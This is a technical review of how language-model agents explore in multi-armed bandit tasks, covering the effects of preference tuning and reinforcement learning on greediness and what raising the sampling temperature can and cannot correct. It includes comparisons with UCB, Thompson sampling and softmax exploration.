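In one experiment, the horizon task, the agent sees four payouts from two slot machines and then makes either one choice or six. Trying a machine to learn about it is worthwhile only with six choices, so the difference in behavior between the two cases measures exploration. In some games, the agent sees three payouts from one machine and one from the other. If it picks the less familiar machine more often when it has six choices than when it has one, this counts as directed exploration. In other games, it sees two payouts from each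 machine. If its choice depends less on the difference in payouts when it has six choices, this counts as random exploration.

Most of the well-known models in the main comparison earned more than human players on this task but explored less. The exception was the chat version of Llama-2-70B, which showed more random exploration than people. Coda-Forno and colleagues list random exploration among the behaviours on which it differed markedly from its base model, so in this one pair the tuned model explored more by this measure.

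However, all these tests ran at temperature 0, where the same prompt always gives the same answer. "Random exploration" here therefore means how choices vary from one set of payouts to another. The result shows that tuning changed which machine the model ranked first, but not whether it made the model's sampling less random. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

Coda-Forno and colleagues analysed the effect of RLHF across all their models, but on other behaviours. Models with RLHF were closer to people overall, with an average distance 11.7% smaller across the ten measures. They also did better on a test of "meta-cognition", where their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In this test, the agent plays a bandit with two machines that swap places every 18 to 22 rounds and states its confidence after each choice. Tuned models were less well calibrated in other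 tests, but the results don't conflict, because those tests measured token probabilities rather than a number the model writes down. An agent that judges its own confidence well could use it to decide when to explore, but they didn't test whether any of the models did.

A brief search found no other bandit experiment with base and tuned versions of the same model, and none that compared them while sampling at temperature 1.

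### Training on the bandit itself

Two studies make a different comparison, testing a model before and after it trains directly on bandit tasks. In both, the model was already instruction-tuned before this training, so the studies can show what further training does to exploration but not what the original tuning did.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On bandits with ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms in 50 rounds with reasoning, and the two larger ones tried about 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. The models tried few new arms after the first ten rounds because they kept returning to the best arm they had found. With 20 arms, the larger models tried only 45%.

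Schmied and colleagues also asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the index of every arm and then act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and made what Schmied and colleagues class as a greedy choice 58% of the time. They call this a gap between knowing and doing.

They define the required arm as the one with the highest index overall and the greedy arm as the one with the highest index among arms already tried, so the two can differ only while some arm is untried. In the 58%, the model had identified an untried arm as the one to choose, then chose one it had already tried. Its knowledge of the algorithm was adequate and a posterior played no role, so sharpened posterior sampling describes this failure poorly.

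They then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning, using the bandit's own rewards, and regret fell for both. In the smaller model, coverage of the ten arms first dropped and then rose, ending 12 percentage points higher after 30,000 updates. An extra reward for trying new arms during training raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%.

This fits the earlier argument that training on whole runs encourages exploration, because Schmied and colleagues credited each choice with its own reward and those from later rounds.

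Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, found the opposite change in greediness. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who tested small transformers for posterior sampling.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four ways on runs of 50 rounds. One version learned from worked examples of UCB. The other three learned by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward: the bandit's payouts, the chosen arm's true average payout, or a match with UCB's choice. They tested each version on 64 five-armed Gaussian bandits for 300 rounds.

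| Agent | Best arm, all 300 rounds | Greedy choices, first 50 rounds | No pull of the best arm from round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 83.3% | 4.7% |
| Greedy algorithm | 71.7% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen before bandit training | 63.1% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 81.3% | 83.5% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for payouts | 79.8% | 78.3% | 4.7% |
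| Rewarded for the arm's true average | 81.1% | 83.7% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 85.4% | 9.4% |

All four trained versions picked the best arm more often than the original model and had lower average regret. They also became much greedier, and some runs now abandoned the best arm for good, which is called a suffix failure. The increase in suffix failures is small in absolute terms. With 64 runs, 9.4% is six runs and 4.7% is three. If we treat the runs as independent, only the version rewarded for matching UCB has a suffix failure rate that differs from the original model's by more than chance would easily explain, and no version's rate differs clearly from that of UCB itself.

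The reasoning texts offer better evidence that this version had learned to give up on arms. In the version of UCB that Chen and colleagues use, the bonus in round $t$ for an arm with $n_a$ pulls is $C\sqrt{\ln t/n_a}$. In 98% of its texts, the trained model instead cited a bonus of

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}} .$$

This bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls, so it stays fixed while the agent ignores the arm. With $C$ at 0.5, as in the experiment, the learned bonus for an arm pulled twice is 0.37. If that arm's average is 0.5 below the leader's, the bonus is too small to make up the difference, and the agent doesn't return to the arm unless the leader's average falls. Under UCB the bonus keeps growing, and if all the other pulls go to the leader, the agent tries the neglected arm again before round 50.

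Chen and colleagues explain the shift by the behaviour of the teacher, UCB. As its uncertainty shrinks, UCB increasingly picks the arm that looks best, so a model can earn most of the imitation reward by being greedy. The table supports this. UCB made the greedy choice in 83.3% of the first 50 rounds, so an agent that was always greedy would match it about that often on the same records.

The original model's row is the most relevant to preference tuning. Chen and colleagues call this model pre-trained, but it is the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. It had no suffix failures in 64 runs and made fewer greedy choices than Thompson sampling. It explored too much, or at least switched too often, earning 0.79 per round over 300 rounds, against 1.00 for Thompson sampling. An instruction-tuned model can therefore be less greedy than it should be.

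The models' different starting points also help explain why the two studies' results differ. Gemma initially tried too few arms and training made it try more, while Qwen initially spread its choices too widely and training made it concentrate them. In both cases, training moved the model towards behaviour that earned more reward over runs of 50 rounds. Such training favours exploration that raises reward quickly, and it does not penalise a lock-in that would reduce reward only after the run ends.

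The same Qwen model that explored too much in Chen and colleagues' bandit task explored too little in Choi and colleagues' test, where it committed to one of two peers within a few rounds. Both prompts summarised earlier rounds, but the tasks differed in the number of options, the kind of reward and the story around the choice, and Chen and colleagues' prompt asked explicitly for reasoning. Tuning therefore did not give this model the same level of greediness in every task.

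### Copying, missing summaries and the names of the arms

A tendency to repeat whatever the prompt already contains could explain lock-in even if a model isn't greedy. Schmied and colleagues tested for this tendency by generating random records of a ten-armed bandit and repeating the last action up to 100 times. The smallest Gemma model chose the most frequent arm in 96% of cases, even when that arm paid badly, and gave it a higher probability with each repetition. The largest model did so in only 14% of cases, but it was greedy. The same tendency would explain why GPT-4, when given the full list of past rounds, got stuck on arms that weren't the best so far.

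Schmied and colleagues suspect that copying comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue existing patterns, but they didn't test base models. Their explanation agrees with one of West and Potts's findings, that tuned models, rather than base models, avoided repeats in lists of random numbers. Reinforcement learning on the bandit reduced copying in the smallest Gemma model. When the record contained ten repetitions or fewer, the share of choices that went to the most frequent arm fell from 70% to 35%, but with many repetitions it stayed high.

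A second explanation is that models fail to work out the averages from a long list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this by replacing the summary with the full list in the one prompt that worked. Suffix failures rose from one run in 40 to five in 40, and they regard the summary as essential. But a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. A summary is also not enough by itself. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had slightly more suffix failures with a summary than without one, and the models in Choi and colleagues' test locked in even though their prompts supplied the totals.

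Schmied and colleagues found that the largest Gemma model came close to UCB when every arm was tried once at the start. The model could choose well among arms it had seen, so most of its regret when left to explore on its own came from leaving arms untried.

Prompt wording also affects exploration. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that state only a broad goal with prompts that tell the model to explore, and found that models given only the goal often settled early on a worse arm.

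The names of the arms can change how much a model explores. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the condition discussed here, the rewards had no noise, so a single pull revealed an arm's exact reward. They changed only the labels. Some runs used random strings such as "f4tjo5", and others used words that suggest an order, such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, the worst arm was labeled "Highest". They tested OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with ten runs per condition.

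The table gives regret in the version that openly describes a bandit problem. Regret ranges from 0 (always picking the best arm) to 1 (always picking the worst). UCB, which ignores labels, scored 0.15.

| Model | Random strings | Rank labels, correct | Rank labels, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

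When the arms were labelled with random strings, Qwen3 explored about as well as UCB. When the labels were misleading, it mostly stayed with the worst arm. OLMo chose the worst arm in every round of the clothing recommendation task when the rank labels were misleading. Most labels had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing task when the misleading labels were names of garments unsuited to the user or climate.

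The sign of the rewards had a similar effect. When Austin and colleagues shifted the average rewards to −25, −50 and −75, keeping the gaps between arms the same, the models explored much more. They also fixed the first reward at values between −2 and 2, and Qwen3 and OLMo were far more likely to switch arms when that reward was negative. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the choices of an algorithm such as UCB.

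A Bayesian agent that reads "Highest" on one arm has good reason to expect a high reward from it, so Austin and colleagues are too strict in counting any influence of the labels as a departure from sound decision-making. With a strong enough prior, Thompson sampling would also rarely try the other arms. The sign of the reward can also reasonably influence an agent, because one that expects positive rewards will take −25 as evidence that it chose badly. The experiment shows that an agent can stop exploring because it starts with a confident belief, without any sharpening of its action probabilities.

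Austin and colleagues trace these beliefs to pretraining. All three of their models are tuned, so the experiment can't rule out that tuning strengthened the beliefs. But with the weights fixed, changing the labels takes a tuned model from exploring well to hardly exploring at all.

### A comparison that would isolate tuning

The missing experiment requires a model whose developers have released a version from every stage of training. The Llama 3.1 base model and the three Tulu stages that West and Potts used would work. All four would get the same prompt, written as text to continue so that the base model can handle it, with random strings as arm names. Each would answer with a single token sampled at temperature 1.

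The first step would use fixed records of pulls and rewards, so that every version sees the same data. For each record, the experimenter reads off the probabilities of the arms and fits a line to their log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(b\mid h)}=\alpha+\gamma\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b\mid h)} .$$

If tuning only sharpens the base model's probabilities, $\gamma$ is above 1 and the points lie on a line through zero. A fixed preference for one name shows up in $\alpha$, and shuffling the names would average it out. If the points scatter widely around the line, tuning has changed how the model uses the record. Comparing the base model's probabilities with those of Thompson sampling would show whether the base model had a posterior for tuning to sharpen.

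In the second step, each version would play full runs, because small errors in single rounds can add up to a lock-in. Detecting a rise in suffix failures from 20% to 40%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 80 runs per version, so ten are far too few. With 500 rounds per run and four versions, that is 160,000 queries, fewer than the roughly 200,000 that Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent to GPT-3.5 alone.

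A third step could borrow from Phan and colleagues' simulations and give the tuned model records that the base model collected. If the tuned model then chose well, its own runs must have failed for lack of data. Repeating these steps with reasoning would be harder, because a base model needs worked examples to reason in a usable form, and those examples may also teach it how to explore.

### How much of the greediness tuning explains

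Without such an experiment, nobody can measure how much of the weak exploration is due to preference tuning. But sharpening can't account for the failures at temperature 0, which include GPT-4's greedy choices when it had a summary. Tuning might still have contributed to those failures by changing how the model ranks the arms, for instance because raters prefer answers that recommend the option with the better record. No bandit experiment has tested this.

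The strongest evidence for sharpening comes from GPT-4 with the basic prompt at temperature 1, which sampled its answers directly but almost never tried some of the arms. In West and Potts's games, tuned models were far more predictable than their base models, so tuning plausibly produced much of this concentration, though the base version of GPT-4 never played the bandit. Because the tuned model so often favoured an arm that wasn't ahead, flattening its distribution would make it try more arms without choosing much better among them.

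## What raising the temperature can and cannot undo

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises a model's probabilities to the power $1/T$, so it exactly reverses tuning that only raised them to the power $T$. Suppose a base model names one of three arms in a single token, choosing each with its posterior probability of being best (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1). If tuning cubes and rescales these probabilities, they become 0.974, 0.023 and 0.003. Sampling the tuned model at $T=3$ restores the original probabilities. The same temperature works in every round if tuning applied the same power to every record.

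Typicality bias alone would sharpen the distribution over equally good one-word answers in this way. Slocum and colleagues also consider raising the temperature an effective correction when the answer is a single token, as on a multiple-choice question.

Even then, the temperature should apply only to the names of the arms. Suppose the vocabulary holds 100,000 other tokens, all equally likely, with a combined probability of 0.0001. Each has a probability of one in a billion, which becomes a weight of 0.001 at $T=3$. Together they have a weight of 100, against 1.4 for the three arms, so nearly 99% of samples are not arm names. A program that can read the model's probabilities avoids this by discarding the other tokens before it applies the temperature.

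### Tuning that favours one answer

Now suppose tuning multiplies the first arm's probability by 20 for reasons unrelated to the evidence, perhaps because raters like the sound of its name. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.979, 0.014 and 0.007, almost the same as after cubing. But $T=3$ gives 0.697, 0.169 and 0.134. The first arm's probability is about right, but the higher temperature has reduced the ratio of the second to the third from 2, which tuning had preserved, to 1.26.

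If tuning had favoured the third arm by the same factor, the probabilities would be 0.241, 0.069 and 0.690. Temperature never changes the order of the options, so the agent would still pick the third arm most often at every temperature, even though that arm is the least likely to be best.

Tuning can also both raise the probabilities to a power and add a constant preference for one arm. In the line fitted to log-odds in the previous section, $\gamma$ is the power and $\alpha$ is the preference. A temperature divides both by $T$, so setting $T=\gamma$ corrects the power but leaves a preference of $\alpha/\gamma$. If tuning cubes the probabilities and then multiplies the first by 20, $T=3$ gives 0.864, 0.091 and 0.045. The second and third arms are back in the right ratio, but the agent picks each less than half as often as it should.

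A temperature that gives the right probability for one record can give the wrong one for the next. The earlier agent should pick arm B with probability 1/7 but picks it with probability 1/347, because raters prefer "A" by 60 to 40. A temperature of 3.26 restores exactly 1/7. Suppose the agent then pulls B once more and the raters' preference stays the same. Thompson sampling would raise B's probability to 0.286 after a success and lower it to 0.071 after a failure. The tuned model at $T=3.26$ moves only to 0.179 or 0.116, because the temperature weakens the effect of the evidence along with the effect of the raters' preference.

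### Tokens and whole responses

Preference tuning scores whole responses, so any exponent it applies acts on the probability of a whole response. The usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that the two are not equivalent and call the belief that they are a common misconception.

A two-step tree shows the difference. Suppose an agent names an arm, A or B, and then explains the choice in one word. It always explains A with the same word, but explains B with one of four equally likely words. The base model picks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, so each of the four B responses has probability 0.15. Tuning then squares the probability of each whole response and rescales the results to sum to 1.

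| | A (one response) | B (each of four responses) | B in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Tuned model | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Tuned model, $T=2$ on each token | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Tuned model, $T=2$ on whole responses | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Tuning makes A more likely than B because B's probability is spread over four texts, and squaring shrinks small probabilities by the largest factor. Raising the temperature on each token evens out the probabilities of 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B, so it can move B's towards one half but never above it. Raising the temperature on whole responses can make B more likely than A again.

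More generally, let $p(x)$ be the probability of a complete response $x$. The two methods give a possible next token the weights

$$\Big(\sum_x p(x)\Big)^{1/T}\ \text{(each token)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_x p(x)^{1/T}\ \text{(whole responses)},$$

where both sums run over all responses that continue the present text with that token. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a result by Ji and colleagues that splits the response-level weight into the token-level weight and a factor for what can follow. In the tree at $T=2$, this factor is 1 for A and $4\times\sqrt{0.25}=2$ for B. The weights are therefore $0.8\times1$ and $0.6\times2$, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6.

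A long text has too many possible continuations to list, so sampling at the level of whole responses requires an approximation. Karan and Du's method writes a response, picks a random position in it and rewrites everything from there on. It accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely the two versions are, then repeats the process many times. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) puts the computation required at about 8.8 times that of ordinary sampling on MATH500 problems. Karan and Du use powers above 1 to sharpen base models for mathematics and coding. Flattening a tuned model would take a power below 1, which the same method could target in principle.

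Slocum and colleagues build the flattening into training instead. If the entropy bonus is $k$ times its usual size, the optimum is the ordinary tuned distribution at a response-level temperature of $k$. This keeps whole responses in the same order of likelihood, which a per-token temperature may not do. Like any other temperature, though, it flattens the reference model's probabilities along with the rewards, so a preference unrelated to the evidence becomes weaker but doesn't disappear.

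Raising the temperature of each token also damages long texts. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. At the standard temperature, the stories were fluent but kept reusing the same name for the doctor. At 1.4, they varied more but contained many non-words, and one of the published examples breaks down into fragments of program code. If an agent has to reason for several hundred tokens, its reasoning could become incoherent in this way well before its choice of arm became as random as sampling from a posterior requires.

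### Reasoning that settles the choice

When an agent reasons first, its reasoning may leave almost no uncertainty in the final token for temperature to act on. Suppose 36 out of 37 reasoning texts favor A and one favors B, and the model then names the favored arm with probability 0.999. Raising only the final token's temperature to 2 lowers this probability to 0.969. The agent now pulls B in 5.6% of rounds instead of 2.8%, but more than half of those pulls contradict its own reasoning. These contradictions are equally common whether the agent has pulled B twice or a thousand times, so they are undirected noise.

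In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured how gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, settles on a move as it reasons. The model had to move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, made it choose among four moves, and recorded the probability of each. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. At the last point measured, it matched the actual move in all 1,276 decisions.

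Okcu and colleagues also gave the model reasoning it had written for a different decision, and its choice followed that reasoning. A higher temperature during the reasoning could therefore change what this agent chooses, mostly by changing the first half of the text. But the choices would match draws from the posterior only if the reasoning favoured each arm as often as the evidence justifies.

In some tasks the reasoning has less influence on the choice. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3 models after each sentence. The 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The choice almost never changed when the task was to select one tool from a list, which resembles picking an arm.

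*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before the model wrote any reasoning. Altering the activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often then justified the new decision. If an agent chooses an arm this early, raising the temperature during the reasoning mainly varies the justification.

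Other models decide while they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how well classifiers could predict a model's decision about whether to intervene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, classifiers using the model's activations scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 from the input text alone. With reasoning switched off, the score was 0.997. None of these experiments used a bandit, so it's unclear when a bandit agent usually settles on an arm.

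### Softmax choice and Thompson sampling

Temperature also controls an older exploration method, softmax or Boltzmann exploration. The agent picks arm $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat\mu_a/\tau)$, where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's estimated average reward and $\tau$ is a temperature.

Suppose the agent knows that arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6, and its posterior mean for arm B is 0.4. If it has pulled B only three times, with one success, its posterior for B is Beta(2, 3). The probability that B is better than A is then

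$$P(\theta_B>0.6)=0.4^4+4\times0.6\times0.4^3\approx0.18,$$

so Thompson sampling tries B in about 18% of rounds. If the posterior is Beta(400, 600), after 998 pulls, the mean is still 0.4 but the probability is less than one in $10^{30}$. Thompson sampling has in effect stopped trying B.

A softmax on the means treats the two cases alike, picking B in 18% of rounds at $\tau=0.13$. After 998 pulls, the agent learns nothing useful from these choices, and they lower its average reward by 0.036 per round. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.029 cuts them to one round in a thousand, but the agent then tries the barely known arm just as rarely. Russo and colleagues point out that such random exploration wastes more effort as the number of actions grows. With 20 well-known arms like B and one like A, a softmax at $\tau=0.13$ picks an inferior arm in 81% of rounds.

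The sampling temperature has the same weakness if a language model's token scores depend only on how good each arm looks, and not on how much data supports that impression. This holds even though token scores aren't estimates of average reward.

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) showed why it is hard to lower the temperature correctly as data accumulate. Let $\eta_t=1/\tau_t$ be the inverse temperature in round $t$ and $\Delta$ the difference between the average rewards of two arms. Even an agent that already knew both averages would pull the worse arm too often unless $\eta_t$ grew roughly as $\ln t/\Delta$.

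Cooling quickly from the start, however, can leave the agent permanently stuck on a worse option. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider one arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better one that gives 1 with a probability somewhat above 0.5 and otherwise 0. As long as the better arm has given only zeros, the agent picks it with a probability below $e^{-\eta_t/2}$. If $\eta_t=4\ln t$, this is below $1/t^2$, and these probabilities add up to less than 0.1 over all rounds after the tenth. An agent that has seen only zeros from the better arm in the first ten rounds therefore has a more than 90% chance of never trying it again. Expected regret grows linearly for this schedule and for any other where $\eta_t$ exceeds $2\ln t$ from the start.

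Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that regret is logarithmic in the number of rounds $N$ for a schedule whose temperature never rises. The schedule keeps $\tau$ at 1 for the first $16eK\ln N/\Delta^2$ rounds, where $K$ is the number of arms, and then lowers it. They call this schedule non-monotone, but it is monotone, so their summary that every monotone schedule is suboptimal is slightly too strong. The main difficulty is that setting the schedule requires knowing $\Delta$ and $N$ in advance. With two arms and $\Delta=0.2$, the initial phase takes 25,000 rounds of a run of 100,000, and it would not finish in a run of 10,000.

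Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues trace the problem to softmax choice ignoring how uncertain each estimate is. Softmax choice is equivalent to adding random noise of the same scale to every arm's estimate and picking the highest total. They instead scale each arm's noise by $1/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n_a$ is its number of pulls, so an arm with 5 pulls gets about 14 times as much noise as one with 1,000. This reduces regret to at most order $\sqrt{KN}\log K$ without advance knowledge of $\Delta$ or $N$. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) adds a small amount of pure exploration to the softmax. A language model's sampling temperature can't imitate the first solution, because it is a single number that applies to every arm.

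### Fresh noise and sustained plans

In a bandit, each pull gives its own reward. Other tasks give a reward only after a series of correct moves, and choosing randomly at each step rarely produces one. If an agent needs $n$ correct moves in a row and picks each of two possible moves with probability 1/2, it succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in a thousand for 10 moves and one in a million for 20.

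Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, use the example of a diver who starts at the top left of an $N\times N$ grid. Each move takes the diver down one row and either left or right. A chest at the bottom right is equally likely to hold a treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$. The diver can open it only by moving right at every step, and each of those moves gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. In a new cell, the diver doesn't know which of the two actions leads right.

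A greedy agent never goes to the chest, because the chest's contents are worth zero on average and the trip carries a penalty. Softmax exploration reaches the chest only by chance, which takes on the order of $2^N$ episodes. An agent that draws a hypothesis before each episode assumes half the time that the chest holds treasure, until it has looked inside. In those episodes it moves right in every cell where it knows how, and learns the way through at least one more cell. It finds the best strategy within about $2N$ episodes on average. For $N=20$ that is about 40 episodes, against about a million for softmax exploration.

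The agent also has to keep its hypothesis for the whole episode. If it knew how to move right in every cell but redrew its guess about the chest's contents at each step, it would again move right all the way with probability $2^{-N}$. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches in neural-network agents on chains of increasing length. The agent that kept one sampled estimate of future rewards for a whole episode coped well with longer chains, but an otherwise identical agent that drew a new estimate at every step did not.

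Many tasks are easier to explore. The same experimenters note that in many Atari games, the best strategy earns small rewards along the way, which may explain why random noise at each step works well there.

A language model can stick to one hypothesis by writing out a whole plan. Suppose half of a model's plans turn right at every step and half turn left at every step. The first move is a random draw, and the later moves follow from it. If the model continues the pattern correctly with probability 0.99 per step, a plan stays consistent over 50 further steps 61% of the time. At $T=2$, the probability per step falls to 0.909, and the plan stays consistent only 0.8% of the time. If the model favors one direction, the higher temperature makes its first move more random, but it also makes the later moves less likely to match the first.

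*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) describes an agent that separates these two kinds of randomness. At the start of each episode, a language model writes one hypothesis about the environment, such as the target word in the word-guessing game Wordle. A second model acts on this hypothesis for the whole episode, and a third then updates a written summary of what is known and still unknown about the environment. Each model has its own temperature, so a designer can vary the hypotheses more without making the moves erratic.

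### What the distribution has to track

Temperature can produce Thompson-style exploration only if it acts on a distribution that already tracks uncertainty about the environment. To test this, one can show a model two records in which arm B has the same average but very different numbers of pulls, such as 2 successes in 5 pulls and 400 in 1,000. If the model gives the arms the same probabilities in both cases, as a softmax on the means would, changing the temperature will not make them differ, because it changes both distributions in the same way.

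A model may also have information that its action probabilities don't reflect. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen move, then made the move anyway. If an agent expresses uncertainty about an arm when asked directly, but that uncertainty has no effect on its choices, raising the temperature won't make its choices depend on it.

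When the action probabilities do track uncertainty, the exact temperature matters much less. In the earlier example, arm A pays with a known probability of 0.6 and arm B has a posterior mean of 0.4. If tuning has cubed and rescaled the Thompson probabilities, the agent picks B in only 1% of rounds after three pulls of B. The right temperature, $T=3$, brings this back to 18%, while $T=2$ gives 9% and $T=6$ gives 32%. After 998 pulls, the probability of picking B is below one in $10^{14}$ at all three temperatures. With the wrong temperature, the agent explores somewhat too little or too much at first, but it still stops trying B once the evidence against it is strong.

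## What experiments with temperature found

Experimenters have changed the sampling temperature at different points in an agent's decision. In some agents, a model writes a guess about every arm, and a separate rule or a second model acts on it. Raising the temperature of the guess varies the beliefs behind the choice. In other agents, the model names the arm itself, sometimes after reasoning, and raising the temperature of that answer varies the choice directly.

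### Sampling a hypothesis

Arumugam and Griffiths tested the three-model agent described earlier, with a copy of GPT-4o in each role, on the same five-armed bandit as Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where the mean reward is 0.6 for the best arm and 0.4 for the others. The first copy kept the written posterior, starting from a Beta(1, 1) distribution for each arm. The second, the sampler, wrote a plausible expected reward for each arm, and the third picked the arm with the highest. They tried four temperatures for the sampler and left the other two copies at 1. They ran each setting 20 times for 100 rounds, and classic Thompson sampling 1,000 times.

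Even at temperature 1, the agent played almost greedily in many runs, because the numbers it sampled tended to be higher for the arm with the most successes so far. Above 1, it moved away from the weaker arms more gradually, as Thompson sampling does. At 1.2, its regret over the 100 rounds was lower than classic Thompson sampling's.

The sampler was the weak point. The written posterior recorded successes and failures, and the last copy of the model had little trouble picking the highest number. But a sampler given "Beta(4, 2)" for one arm and "Beta(1, 2)" for another might write numbers close to the two means, 0.67 and 0.33, every time. The agent would then always pick the first arm, even though its written posterior was correct.

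A temperature of 1.2 is a small correction. Applied to the whole sampled number, it makes each result count as 0.83 of a result. If the sampler had sharpened the posterior to the fifth power, a temperature of 1.2 would lower that power only to 4.2. The change in behaviour between 1 and 1.2 therefore suggests either that GPT-4o's numbers were only moderately too narrow or that the higher temperature produced erratic numbers unrelated to the counts. The regret curves are consistent with both explanations.

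Lower regret than Thompson sampling also doesn't show that a temperature of 1.2 restores posterior sampling. Regret in a single run can range from 0 to 20. If its standard deviation across runs is 4, an average over 20 runs has a standard error of 0.9. Picking the best of four settings also makes that setting look better than it is. Short runs favour agents that explore less than Thompson sampling, as Chapelle and Li found when they narrowed the posteriors. Arumugam and Griffiths expect the greedy-like play to produce linear regret over more rounds.

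In the other tasks, every temperature stayed at 1. The agent explored well in Wordle and in a combination lock with 720 possible codes and eight attempts. Feedback on each letter or digit rules out hypotheses in these games, so even an agent that always guesses the most likely remaining answer tries something new each time. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o's list of possible causes sometimes left out the true one, and the agent did much better when the list was guaranteed to include it.

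In RiverSwim, a swimmer has to push upstream against a current to reach a large reward. GPT-4o struggled to update its written beliefs and had linear regret even on a river with three positions. A higher sampling temperature would not have fixed those beliefs. With o1-mini in all three roles, regret was about as low as with the classic method.

### Reward predictions that cool over time

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, also leave the choice of arm to a program. Four numbers describe each arm, and an unknown function of these numbers gives its average reward. The model predicts each arm's reward in turn from a prompt that lists the earlier pulls and their rewards. The program then picks the arm with the highest predicted reward. The temperature starts high and falls during the run.

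With 16 arms and GPT-3.5-Turbo, this agent had lower regret for all four kinds of reward function than a second agent, in which the same model chose arms directly. The second agent used the prompt that had worked best for GPT-3.5 in the experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. When rewards were a linear function of the four numbers, the first agent did about as well as a version of UCB designed for that case. Sun and colleagues also found that a falling temperature worked better than a fixed one.

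However, a sampled reward prediction differs from a draw from the posterior over average rewards. At temperature 1, a perfect predictor's samples would include the noise in the payout itself, so the agent would resemble the payout simulator described earlier, which never stops pulling bad arms. Cooling removes this noise late in the run, which may be why it helps. It does so at the same rate for every arm, regardless of how many times the agent has pulled it. This is less harmful here than in an ordinary bandit because the arms share a reward function, so each pull gives information about all 16 arms and uncertainty about them falls roughly together.

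A second algorithm from Sun and colleagues sets the temperature to 0 and takes its randomness from a formula. If $\hat\ell_i$ is the predicted loss (the negative of the reward) of arm $i$ and $\hat\ell_{\min}$ the lowest predicted loss, the program picks each arm other than the favourite with probability

$$p_i=\frac{1}{\mu+\gamma(\hat\ell_i-\hat\ell_{\min})},$$

and gives the remaining probability to the favourite. With $\mu=16$ and $\gamma=100$, for example, an arm whose predicted loss is 0.2 above the minimum has a 1 in 36 chance. This agent also beat direct choice. Its regret was higher than that of the agent with the falling temperature, though it varied less between runs. The two agents use different exploration rules, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of temperature.

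### Naming the arm directly

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest test of temperature when a model makes its choice. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose between two planets, X and Y, by writing a single letter. In one bandit, both planets gave a reward with probability 0.25. In the other, X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds in every condition.

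Wang and colleagues varied both temperature and top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. They tested temperature 0 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 1, and temperature 2 with top-p 1. They conclude that the models choose almost deterministically under all four settings.

Two of the settings used a top-p of 0.5, which made any other result very unlikely. When only two answers are likely, one of them nearly always has at least half the probability, so this cutoff removes the other at any temperature. Only the two settings with a top-p of 1 let the model sample freely.

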